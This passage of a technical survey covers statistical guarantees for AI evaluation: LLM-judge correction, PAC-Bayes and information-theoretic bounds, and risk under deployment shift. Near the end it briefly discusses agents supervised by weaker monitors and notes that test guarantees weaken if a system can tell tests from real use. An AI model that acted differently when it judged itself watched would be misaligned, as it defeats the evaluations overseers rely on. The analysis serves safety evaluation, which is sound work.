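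For example, suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and the judge detects 80% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Estimating the rate from its verdicts alone would give 5.9%, no matter how many responses it read. An estimate from 500 human labels alone has a standard deviation of 0.97 percentage points. Adding 50,000 judged responses reduces the standard deviation to 0.77 points with $w=1$ and to 0.68 points with the best weight, $w \approx 0.66$.

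With the best weight, the 500 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,030 human labels would give on their own. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluating generative AI, calls this number the effective sample size. An unlimited supply of unlabeled responses would raise it only to about 1,040. The limit is $n/(1-r^2)$, where $n$ is the number of human labels and $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and those labels, so a better judge would help more than additional unlabeled data.

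The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), compared the method with treating predictions as true labels. On all of the paper's real tasks, the intervals from uncorrected predictions did not contain the true value.

The usual intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which is unreliable when failures are rare. If the judge misses no failures among 500 labeled responses, it may still miss failures in up to 0.6% of all responses, at 95% confidence. Adding unlabeled responses does not lower that limit. The correction terms lie between $-w$ and 1, so the bounds for losses with a known range apply to them. An evaluator who needs a finite-sample guarantee can use these bounds on both parts of the estimate and divide $\delta$ between them.

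According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that the evaluator draws the responses to label independently or by another sampling scheme fixed in advance. An evaluator who picks the next comparison based on earlier results needs one of the newer adaptive versions.

### Mutual information between model and data

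Another type of bound uses marginals to measure how strongly a trained model depends on its training data. Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ independent examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ and $W$ the model that training returns. The mutual information $I(W;S)$ is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginals. It is zero if training ignores the data. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $\sigma^2$, then

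$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\,\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and 200 nats of mutual information, training loss and risk differ by at most 10 percentage points on average. The average is over the training sets the developer might have drawn, so the bound does not certify a particular model.

The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality behind PAC-Bayes bounds. Bu and colleagues compare the actual pair $(W,Z_i)$ with an independent pair, in which the model comes from one training run and the example from a fresh draw. For the independent pair the average loss is the average risk, and for the actual pair it is the average training loss on example $i$. For every $\lambda>0$,

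$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{indep}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}[\ell]\big)\;\le\; I(W;Z_i)+\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and minimizing over $\lambda$ bounds the gap for example $i$ by $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}$. The average of these bounds is at most the bound above, because the sum of the $I(W;Z_i)$ is at most $I(W;S)$ when the examples are independent.

The ceiling on the CGF therefore has to hold only when the model and data are drawn independently from their marginals. An earlier version of the bound required it for every fixed model, and neither condition implies the other. If the loss is the squared distance between a guess and a normal variable, its variance grows without limit as the guess gets worse, so no ceiling covers all guesses. But training rarely produces very bad guesses, and the loss under independent draws has a usable CGF. Conversely,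 if the loss is the sum of a model parameter and normal noise, it is sub-Gaussian for each fixed parameter but may not have a mean if training produces extreme parameters often enough.

The squared-distance example also shows how loose the bound can be. When the guess is the average of 100 normal observations with variance 1, the average gap between risk and training loss is 0.02. The bound with $I(W;S)$ is infinite because the observations determine the guess exactly, and the bound with the separate $I(W;Z_i)$ is about 0.14.

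Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, reduce this to about 0.03 by subtracting the loss of the best possible guess on the same observation. This leaves the average gap unchanged, since the best guess does not depend on the training data. But it removes most of the variation in loss that all reasonable guesses share, so the CGF is much smaller. As the number of observations $n$ grows, their bound shrinks like $1/n$, as the true gap does, instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

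Calculating any of these bounds requires the marginal distribution of the model, which is how often each model would result if the developer repeatedly drew a new training set and retrained. Hellström and Durisi (2020) point out in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* that this marginal depends on the unknown data distribution. A developer with one training set and one trained model can hardly estimate it.

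One workaround is to replace the marginal $P_W$ with a distribution $Q$ fixed in advance. Writing $P_{W|S}$ for the distribution of the model given the training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{W|S}\|Q)\big] = I(W;S)+\mathrm{KL}(P_W\|Q).$$

The bound stays valid because the last term, which is how much a wrong guess at the marginal loosens the bound, is never negative. $Q$ plays the same role as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, so the prior that minimizes the KL term on average over training sets is the true marginal, which is unknown.

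Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a different workaround in 2020. The developer collects $2n$ examples in pairs and flips a coin for each pair to decide which member to train on. The bound then depends on how much information the model contains about the coin flips, given all $2n$ examples. This is at most $n\ln2$ nats, even for deterministic training. Because the developer knows the distribution of the coin flips, they could in principle calculate the model's marginal given the examples by retraining on other selections. For a large network, this would take an enormous amount of computation. Hellström and Durisi also note that bounds of this type require a bounded loss.

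A developer can also limit the dependence through the design of the training algorithm. For a finite set of possible models, maximal leakage is the logarithm of a sum over the models, where each model contributes the highest probability that any possible training set gives it. It is at least as large as the mutual information, and calculating it doesn't require the marginal. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* shows that algorithms with bounded maximal leakage have a limited gap between training loss and risk. If training selects one of $M$ models, the leakage is at most $\ln M$, the same term that appears in the union bound. Getting well below that requires adding enough randomness to training that no training set makes any model much more likely than other training sets do.

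## Can the missing knowledge be learned from data?

Some of the missing knowledge can be learned from data. A developer can estimate the variance of a bounded loss from test results, or learn a good prior for a PAC-Bayes bound from training data, and still get a valid guarantee with a somewhat larger margin. But estimating the whole cumulant generating function (CGF) from a sample and inserting the estimate into the Chernoff formula does not give a valid bound, because the CGF can depend on losses too rare to appear in the sample.

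### Averaging the exponentials

The obvious way to estimate a CGF is to replace the expectation with an average over held-out data. For $M$ held-out losses with average $\hat L$, this plug-in estimate is

$$\hat J(\lambda) = \ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M e^{-\lambda\ell_i}\Big)+\lambda\hat L.$$

Masegosa and Ortega used it to plot the rate functions of their CIFAR-10 networks. They ran each network once on the held-out images, then searched for the best $\lambda$ at each gap $a$ by repeatedly halving an interval, because automatic optimizers were unstable.

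They also warn that the estimate is biased. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, at most the logarithm of the true expectation. The second term, $\lambda\hat L$, is correct on average, so the estimated CGF is too low on average, which tends to make the margin too small.

The error is largest when failures are rare. If every test has zero loss, $\hat J(\lambda)$ is zero for every $\lambda$, and so is the margin, which is the smallest value of $s/\lambda$. After 100 such tests, the plug-in method would certify a risk of zero, while the valid limit for yes-or-no failures is 3.0%. Even when some tests fail, the plug-in margin for a non-negative loss cannot exceed the sample average, for the same reason that the true margin cannot exceed the risk.

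Adding a safety allowance to $\hat J$ does not solve the problem. The true CGF contains the term $\lambda L$, so an upper bound on the CGF requires an upper bound on the risk, which is what the CGF was supposed to provide.

### A rare harm

The plug-in method also fails for the upper tail, which matters for estimating total harm over many episodes. Suppose an episode causes a harm $X$ of size 10 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise causes none. At $\lambda=2$,

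$$\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{2X}] = \ln\left(0.9999+0.0001\,e^{20}\right)\approx 10.8.$$

A sample of 3,000 episodes contains no harm 74% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. It contains exactly one harmful episode 22% of the time, which gives an estimate of 12.0, and more harmful episodes give higher estimates. No sample of this size gives an estimate near 10.8, and the average estimate is 3.1.

There is a 9.5% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 episodes causes harm, but an evaluator whose estimate is 0 for every $\lambda$ would conclude that these episodes require no reserve.

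If the evaluator knows that no harm exceeds 10, the same clean sample does support a valid ceiling. With 95% confidence, the average harm is at most 0.1% of the maximum. The convexity argument behind Hoeffding's lemma then gives, for every $\lambda>0$ at once,

$$\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]\;\le\;\ln\left(1+0.001\,(e^{10\lambda}-1)\right),$$

which is 13.1 at $\lambda=2$. If the maximum harm is 100, the ceiling rises to 193.

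### How many samples a CGF needs

Physicists often estimate CGFs from data because they can then need far fewer samples. A direct estimate of a probability that shrinks like $e^{-nI}$ takes roughly $e^n$ samples. If the quantity of interest is a sum of independent parts, estimating the rate function first takes only about $n^2$ samples, according to *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014).

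However, this works only for a limited range of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the largest observation dominates the average of the exponentials, and the estimated CGF becomes a straight line whose slope is that observation. For an unbounded variable, the line is an artifact of the sample, because a new sample would have a different maximum. Rohwer and colleagues calculate how the largest reliable value of $\lambda$, $\lambda_c$, depends on the sample size $M$.

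| Upper tail of the distribution | Growth of $\lambda_c$ with $M$ |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no or uniform variable | no limit on $\lambda$ |
| Density falls linearly to zero at a maximum | $\sqrt M$ |
| Normal | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ |
| Exponential | does not grow |
| Power law | always zero |

For a normal variable, covering twice the range that 1,000 samples can cover takes about a trillion samples. For an exponential variable, the true CGF is infinite beyond $\lambda_c$, but the estimate can't show this because it is finite for any finite sample.

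The usual error bars are reliable only up to $\lambda_c/2$, because the variance of $e^{\lambda X}$ depends on the CGF at $2\lambda$. Between $\lambda_c/2$ and $\lambda_c$, Rohwer and colleagues recommend dividing the sample into batches and measuring how much their estimates differ.

The first row of the table is consistent with the rare-harm example, where the harm is also a yes-or-no variable (0 or 10), because the table describes what happens as the sample grows. Rohwer and colleagues got an accurate estimate from only 20 samples of a variable that equals 1 with probability 40%. The estimate has the right shape once both outcomes have appeared, but for an event with probability 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing both.

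Practical checks can also miss the problem. *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) rejects an estimate when the largest observation contributes more than half of the sum. In the rare-harm example, this check rejects the estimate of 12.0, because a single harmful episode contributes almost the entire sum, but accepts the estimate of 0, because all 3,000 harmless episodes contribute equally.

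### Paying for an estimated variance

Estimating only the variance is much easier. The variance is the expected value of half the squared difference between two independent losses. If the loss has a known range, this quantity is bounded, so test results can give an upper bound on the variance. The empirical Bernstein bound uses this upper bound and splits the allowed failure probability $\delta$ between errors in estimating the variance and the mean.

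In the earlier example with 1,000 tests, Bernstein's margin was 0.0087 for a known variance of 0.01. If the evaluator instead observes a variance of 0.01 in the sample, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.017, which is twice as large but still less than half of Hoeffding's 0.039. In 2013, Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin published a PAC-Bayes version of the empirical Bernstein bound that uses the observed variance of the training loss.

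### Learning the prior from part of the data

Data can also help the developer choose a prior close to the models that training is likely to return. The simplest method is to split the data, train a prior on one part and compute the bound on the other. The prior is independent of the second part, so the theorem applies without changes. The posterior can depend on all the data, but the empirical risk in the bound must be computed on the second part alone.

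Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues used learned priors for support vector machines, a type of classifier, in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (2012). María Pérez-Ortiz and coauthors applied the idea to neural networks in 2021, centering the priors on weights trained on part of the sample.

Learning the prior from some of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound. In an earlier example with 10,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 200 nats and a 2% training error, the risk was at most 6.3%. Suppose the developer uses 5,000 examples to learn the prior, which reduces the KL divergence to 20 nats. If the error on the other 5,000 is also 2%, the limit on the risk falls to 3.9% with Andreas Maurer's refinement of the bound.

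If the developer uses the learned prior as the posterior, the KL divergence is zero and the method amounts to ordinary testing on held-out data. For a single model trained on the first half, 100 errors on the second half give a Clopper–Pearson limit of 2.4%. Learning a prior is therefore worthwhile mainly if training on the second half improves the model enough to justify the looser bound.

### Priors that nobody can compute

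The PAC-Bayes theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the training sample, but the prior may depend on the distribution that generated it. Olivier Catoni used such priors in work from the 2000s. Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, studied them for Gibbs posteriors, which favor models with a low training loss:

$$\rho(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\beta\hat L(\theta)}.$$

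Here $\pi$ is a fixed reference distribution and $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ the posterior does not depend on the data, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the models with the lowest training loss.

The ideal prior is $\mu(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$, which has the true risk in place of the training loss. Nobody can compute $\mu$, but it is still possible to limit the KL divergence of $\rho$ from it. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey, explains the method, which applies the PAC-Bayes theorem twice with the same prior. The KL divergences in the two directions add up to

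$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\rho)=\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\rho[L-\hat L]+\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat L-L]\right),$$

because the unknown normalizing constants cancel. Let $K=\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu)$ and $B=\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. For losses between 0 and 1, the PAC-Bayes theorem with prior $\mu$ limits the first gap on the right to $\sqrt{(K+B)/(2n)}$. It limits the second to $\sqrt{B/(2n)}$, since $\mu$ has zero KL divergence from itself. Hence

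$$K\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2n}}\left(\sqrt{K+B}+\sqrt B\right).$$

The left-hand side equals $(\sqrt{K+B}-\sqrt B)(\sqrt{K+B}+\sqrt B)$, so dividing by the second factor gives $\sqrt{K+B}\le\sqrt B+\beta/\sqrt{2n}$. Inserting this into the theorem yields

$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac1n\left(\sqrt B+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2n}}\right)^2,\qquad q=\mathbb{E}_\rho\hat L,\quad p=\mathbb{E}_\rho L.$$

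The unknown prior no longer appears, and the developer can compute every remaining term. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=5\%$ and a training error of 2%, the limit on the risk is 4.6% for $\beta=1{,}000$ but 47% for $\beta=10{,}000$.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, explain why the bound is loose at large $\beta$. The bound depends on the data only through the training loss. If a Gibbs posterior can fit random labels at some $\beta$, the bound must be high enough to hold for random labels, so it is just as high for real labels with the same training loss. They found that weights sampled at high $\beta$ fit random labels without learning anything useful but did not overfit real data, so the bound is uninformative in the cases where networks do well.

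*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) proves a bound that includes this type as a special case. With this bound, the developer can also build the prior from any known distribution instead of the unknown one.

### Private priors

Dziugaite and Roy propose learning the prior from the full training set while ensuring that it hardly depends on any single example. They use differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and coauthors introduced in 2006 to protect personal data. A randomized procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one example never multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by more than $e^\varepsilon$.

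Privacy limits how much reusing the data can hurt. Suppose a PAC-Bayes bound would fail with probability at most $\delta'$ if the prior came from a separate data set. If an $\varepsilon$-private procedure computes the prior from the same $n$ examples, the bound fails with probability at most

$$e^k\delta'+\frac\delta2,\qquad k=\frac{\varepsilon^2n}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}.$$

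Setting $\delta'=e^{-k}\delta/2$ reduces the total to $\delta$. Since the bound contains $\ln(1/\delta')$, this choice adds $k+\ln2$ nats on top of the KL divergence.

With 10,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, $k$ is about 2 nats for $\varepsilon=0.01$, 65 nats for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 5,100 nats for $\varepsilon=1$. A prior with $\varepsilon=0.1$ is therefore worth using if it reduces the KL divergence by more than about 66 nats. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* extends this approach to other PAC-Bayes bounds.

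One way to get a private prior is to draw a single model from a Gibbs posterior and center a normal distribution on its weights. For losses between 0 and 1, this draw is $2\beta/n$-private, so with 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows $\beta$ up to 500. But drawing exactly from a Gibbs posterior over neural networks is intractable.

In practice, developers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), gradient descent with added random noise. SGLD samples only approximately from the Gibbs posterior, so the privacy result does not apply directly. Dziugaite and Roy prove that the prior's center only needs to be close to a private one. The bound is a certificate only if the developer establishes that closeness. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) uses a single draw from a private Gibbs prior to derive a related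 bound, without the max-information result that leads to $k$.

### Limiting the exponential moment directly

The change-of-measure inequality holds even if the prior depends on the training data. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* emphasizes that the only obstacle to using such a prior is bounding the exponential moment $\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$. The earlier proof swaps the two averages, which is not possible when the prior depends on the data.

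Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, found a simple way around this. Let $q_S(\theta)$ be the probability density with which an algorithm draws model $\theta$ after seeing training set $S$. The argument splits $\ln q_S(\theta)$ into its average over training sets and a fluctuation around that average. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the average is at most the average density, which integrates to one. With $g_\theta=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)$, it follows that

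$$\ln\mathbb{E}_S\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_S}\!\left[e^{\lambda g_\theta}\right]\;\le\;\sup_\theta\,\ln\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[e^{\lambda g_\theta+\ln q_S(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{S'}[\ln q_{S'}(\theta)]}\right].$$

On the right, $\theta$ no longer depends on the data, so the usual inequalities for independent examples apply. For a Gibbs posterior and losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes $\beta\hat L$ by at most $\beta/n$ and the logarithm of the normalizing constant by at most the same amount. The log-density therefore changes by at most $2\beta/n$, and the right-hand side is at most $\frac n8(\frac\lambda n+\frac{2\beta}n)^2$. Using Markov's inequality and optimizing $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data and the draw of the model,

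$$L(\theta)\;\le\;\hat L(\theta)+\frac\beta n+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\beta=1{,}000$, the margin is 11.2 percentage points. An earlier bound of the same kind, from *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, gives 46 points. The approach of Lever and colleagues gives 7.0 points if the developer also uses the plain difference between risk and training loss, but it covers only the average model, not the one the developer draws and deploys.

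Maurer also allows a normal prior centered on the trained weights, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. The KL divergence then counts twice, and there is an extra cost of $6V/\sigma^2$ nats, where $V$ measures how much the trained weights vary between training sets. $V$ depends on the unknown distribution. But if replacing one example never moves the weights by more than $c$, then $V\le nc^2$, so a proof that the algorithm is stable can replace knowledge of the data. (The theorem also requires $12nc^2\le\sigma^2$.)

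All of this still requires knowing something about the losses. Maurer's version for unbounded losses requires a sub-Gaussian variance factor that is valid for every model. Maurer also thinks the method is unlikely to work for $\beta>n$, where the margin for a Gibbs posterior exceeds 100%.

### Reading the KL divergence off the training losses

Two later papers address this case. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) uses the share of the prior that fits the training data well. If models with a training loss no higher than the drawn model's make up a share $e^{-200}$ of the prior, the drawn model's log-density relative to the prior is at most 200 nats for any $\beta$. This share is usually too small to estimate by sampling from the prior.

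Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, calculate the KL divergence from average training losses. Let $m(t)$ be the average training loss of models drawn from the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature $t$. The derivative of $-\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{-t\hat L}]$ with respect to $t$ is exactly $m(t)$. Integrating gives

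$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\int_0^\beta\left(m(t)-m(\beta)\right)dt.$$

If the model drawn at $\beta$ has zero training loss, its risk is at most $2(A+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta))/n$, where $A=\int_0^\beta m(t)\,dt$. With 10,000 examples and $A=200$, this is 4.2%. If the labels are random and $m(t)$ stays near 0.5 up to $t=10{,}000$, then $A$ is at least 5,000 and the bound exceeds 100%. Real and random labels can lead to the same training loss at large $\beta$, but the loss falls at a much smaller $\beta$ for real labels, which makes $A$ and the bound smaller.

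The experiments show the same pattern. Maurer and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9, with $\beta$ up to 64,000. With correct labels, the average training error had fallen from 50% to 17% by $\beta=500$. With random labels, the network eventually reached a training error of about 10%, but the reported bound on its risk stayed above 50%.

On the full ten-digit task, a fully connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a reported risk limit of 24.7%. Among the comparison methods, the lowest limit for the same architecture was 31.6%, from the method of Pérez-Ortiz and coauthors with a prior fixed in advance. Both limits are far above the limit of about 3.7% that a held-out test gives when the error rate is 3.4% on 10,000 fresh images.

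The reported limits are also not rigorous certificates, because SGLD only approximates the Gibbs posterior. Existing theory would require step sizes of about one ten-millionth to control the approximation error, which is impractical. Maurer and colleagues instead train a second network on random labels, for which the true error in a two-way task is 50%. They find the smallest factor that scales the estimated KL divergence enough for the bound to reach 50%, and apply the same factor to the real labels. In the two-way tasks, the factor was 0.77 for digits and 0.89 for CIFAR-10.

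This calibration assumes that the approximation errors are proportional for real and random labels, and that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight on random labels. A certificate needs an upper limit on the true KL divergence, but the theorem alone implies only that the divergence is at least as large as the calibrated value. Maurer and colleagues found that the calibrated bounds were correct in all of their experiments, but they acknowledge that the bounds' tightness is a purely experimental finding.

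A simpler 2026 result by Harel and coauthors covers training that has not yet converged. Suppose training is a random process that starts from the prior and would leave the Gibbs posterior unchanged. The distribution of models then never moves further from the Gibbs posterior in KL divergence, so its KL divergence from the prior is at most $\beta$ times the prior's average training loss. For $\beta=500$ and an average loss of 0.5, this bound is 250 nats at any point in training. Like the bound of Lever and colleagues, it becomes vacuous when $\beta$ is large.

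The table summarizes the methods. All of them also assume independent examples from one distribution.

| Method | What the developer originally needed | What replaces it | What the developer must still know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in CGF | the full CGF | an average over held-out data | that the sample represents all important losses; no valid guarantee otherwise |
| Empirical Bernstein | the variance | the observed variance and a larger margin | the range of the loss |
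| Split data | a good prior fixed in advance | a prior learned from part of the data | the range of the loss |
| Distribution-dependent prior | the KL divergence from an unknown prior | a formula in $\beta$ and $n$ | the range, and exact draws from a Gibbs posterior |
| Private prior | a prior independent of the data | a prior learned privately from all the data | the range, and a proof of privacy |
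| Direct limit on the exponential moment | a prior independent of the data | a limit on the influence of each example | the range or a sub-Gaussian factor, and a proof of stability |
| Integral over temperatures | a direct calculation of the KL divergence | average training losses at smaller $\beta$ | the range, and accurate samples from Gibbs posteriors |

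## What happens when deployment differs from the tested data?

A guarantee for the tested distribution can fail badly in deployment, even if the deployment distribution is close to it. For example, a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 tested requests can occur in 2.3% of real ones after a shift of 0.1 nats. Tighter bounds on the risk require knowing which requests became more common, or observing failures as they happen. Both are harder if the system can tell tests from real use.

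### Risk within a given distance

Let $P$ be the distribution that the evaluator tested and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. The change-of-measure inequality behind PAC-Bayes bounds works for any two distributions, so it applies to requests as well as to models. Setting $h=\lambda\ell$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]}{\lambda}.$$

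If the divergence is at most $K$ nats, putting $K$ into the formula gives an upper limit on the deployment risk. No smaller limit follows from $K$ and the losses under $P$ alone. In the worst case, each request's probability under $P$ is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda\ell}$.

For a harm with a tested rate of 1 in 10,000 and $K=0.1$, the best $\lambda$ is about 5.4 and the upper limit on its rate in deployment is 2.3%. At that limit, harmful requests are 226 times as common as in testing, and all other requests are about 2% rarer. A shift of 0.1 nats is moderate, the same size as when one topic grows from 50% to 72% of requests.

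The table gives the highest possible failure rate in deployment.

| Shift in nats | Tested rate 0.01% | Tested rate 0.1% | Tested rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 0.27% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.38% | 0.82% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 22.1% | 35.7% |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator who allows for a shift of 0.1 nats can therefore claim only that the failure rate is at most 3.7%, rather than at most 0.1%. Making the system safer on the tested distribution hardly helps. To guarantee a failure rate below 0.1% in deployment after such a shift, the tested rate would have to be about $10^{-47}$, which is far too low to confirm by testing.

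The formula has the same form as the Chernoff margin, with $K$ in place of $\frac1n\ln\frac1\delta$ and the upper tail of the loss in place of the lower one. For a sub-Gaussian loss with variance factor $v$, the risk can rise by at most $\sqrt{2vK}$. A shift of 0.1 nats therefore requires about the same margin as having only 30 tests at 95% confidence, but running more tests does not reduce the margin for the shift.

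### Entropic value-at-risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the same quantity to finance in 2012 as the entropic value-at-risk. At level $\alpha$, it is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]}{\alpha},$$

which is the limit above with $K=\ln(1/\alpha)$. By the Chernoff argument for a single draw, the loss reaches this value with probability at most $\alpha$ under $P$. The same number is also the highest average loss under any distribution within $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats of $P$.

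At $\alpha=5\%$, the corresponding shift is 3 nats, and the entropic value-at-risk of the 1-in-10,000 harm is 40%. The more familiar conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, is only 0.2%. It is lower because it equals the worst case over a smaller set of distributions, those that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as under $P$. All of these lie within 3 nats of $P$, but many other distributions within 3 nats make a rare outcome thousands of times as likely.

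### Who could know the size of the shift?

Test results contain no information about $K$, because they all come from $P$. Logs of real requests can provide a lower bound on $K$, such as the divergence between the topic shares in the tests and in the logs, but the guarantee requires an upper bound. Suppose 0.1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests never include. $K$ is then infinite, yet a log of 3,000 requests has a 5% chance of containing none of them.

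A developer who fine-tunes a language model is better able to estimate the divergence, because they can calculate the probability of any response under both the old and the new model. They can then average the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities over sampled responses. Rare responses can still make the estimate inaccurate. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed rewards, nearly all of the 0.1 nats of divergence came from 0.01% of responses, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of these 74% of the time.

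Small shifts also add up over an episode. If fine-tuning shifts an agent's choices by 0.01 nats at each of 100 steps, the episode shifts by 1 nat. A shift that large could raise the rate of a harm from 0.01% of episodes to as much as 15.5%.

### Other measures of distance

The KL limit is pessimistic because it allows for the entire shift making harm more common. Other measures of the shift rule out more of the possible changes. The next table gives four descriptions of the same change, in which one of two topics grows from 50% to 72% of requests. The tested harm rate is again 0.01%.

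| Measure | Size of the shift | Limit on the risk, for losses between 0 and 1 | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (probability that moves) | 0.22 | tested risk plus the shift | 22% |
| KL divergence | 0.10 nats | the formula above | 2.3% |
| Chi-square (mean squared relative change in probability) | 0.19 | tested risk plus $\sigma$ times the square root of the shift | 0.45% |
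| Largest ratio of probabilities | 1.44 | tested risk times the ratio | 0.014% |

All four limits are valid, and the last is the best possible, since all the harm might be in the growing topic. The first three are higher because each must also cover other shifts of the same size. However, a limit on the largest ratio is hard to justify because it has to hold for every kind of request, including ones nobody thought to test.

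### Weighting the tests

An evaluator who knows how much more common each input is in deployment can correct for the shift instead of assuming the worst. Let $w(x)$ be the density of input $x$ in deployment divided by its density in testing. If the same input leads to the same distribution of losses in both settings, a condition called covariate shift, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)\,\ell].$$

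Reweighting by known shares of topics is the special case where $w$ is constant within each topic.

If $w$ never exceeds 10, the evaluator can keep each test with probability $w(x)/10$. The remaining tests are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the usual bounds apply. Of 3,000 tests, about 300 remain, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

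Ryan Tibshirani and coauthors extended conformal prediction to covariate shift in 2019. The same idea works for conformal risk control. The developer picks the least cautious setting $\theta$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)+w(x_{n+1})\,B}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x_{n+1})}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where $x_{n+1}$ is the new input and $B$ the largest possible loss. The imaginary worst-case test now counts in proportion to the new input's weight. If 999 tests have weight 1 and the new input has weight 100, the imaginary test alone contributes 9.1% of the maximum loss. No setting then satisfies the condition for a 5% target, and the system has to use its most cautious setting, for example by declining to answer.

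Developers rarely know $w$ and often estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish tested inputs from deployment inputs. For losses between 0 and 1, errors in the weights can raise the expected loss by up to the total variation distance between the true deployment distribution and the one the weights imply. Correct weights do not help if the covariate shift condition fails. For example, a command that was harmless in testing may delete files after a software update, even though the input is the same.

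### Adjusting after each failure

Online methods need no assumption about the distribution, but they do need to observe the losses in deployment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one called Conformal Decision Theory, which Lekeufack and coauthors introduced in 2024. After each action, the system updates its level of caution:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

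Here $\alpha$ is the target loss and $\eta>0$ is the step size. Each failure makes the system more cautious, and each success makes it slightly less cautious.

Adding up the updates over $T$ actions shows why this works:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t=\alpha T+\frac{\theta_{T+1}-\theta_1}{\eta}.$$

Suppose the system never fails when $\theta$ is at or above some level $\theta_{\text{safe}}$. Then $\theta$ can never exceed $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ by more than one step, so the total loss is at most $\alpha T+(\theta_{\text{safe}}-\theta_1)/\eta+1$. With a target of 0.1%, a step size of 0.05, a starting level of 0 and a safe level of 1, the system fails at most 121 times in 100,000 requests.

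This holds without a failure probability $\delta$ for every sequence of requests, even one that an adversary chooses. The general theorem also allows failures to continue for a limited time after the system reaches the safe level. Overman and Bayati apply it to agents supervised by weaker models, with a fallback action such as doing nothing. On a set of coding tasks and a set of text-based games, the observed violation rates closely matched the targets.

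As with test results, the guarantee covers only the failures that the monitor detects. The method also relies on failures that have already happened, so it suits frequent, minor harms but cannot prevent an irreversible first failure.

### Optimization as a source of shift

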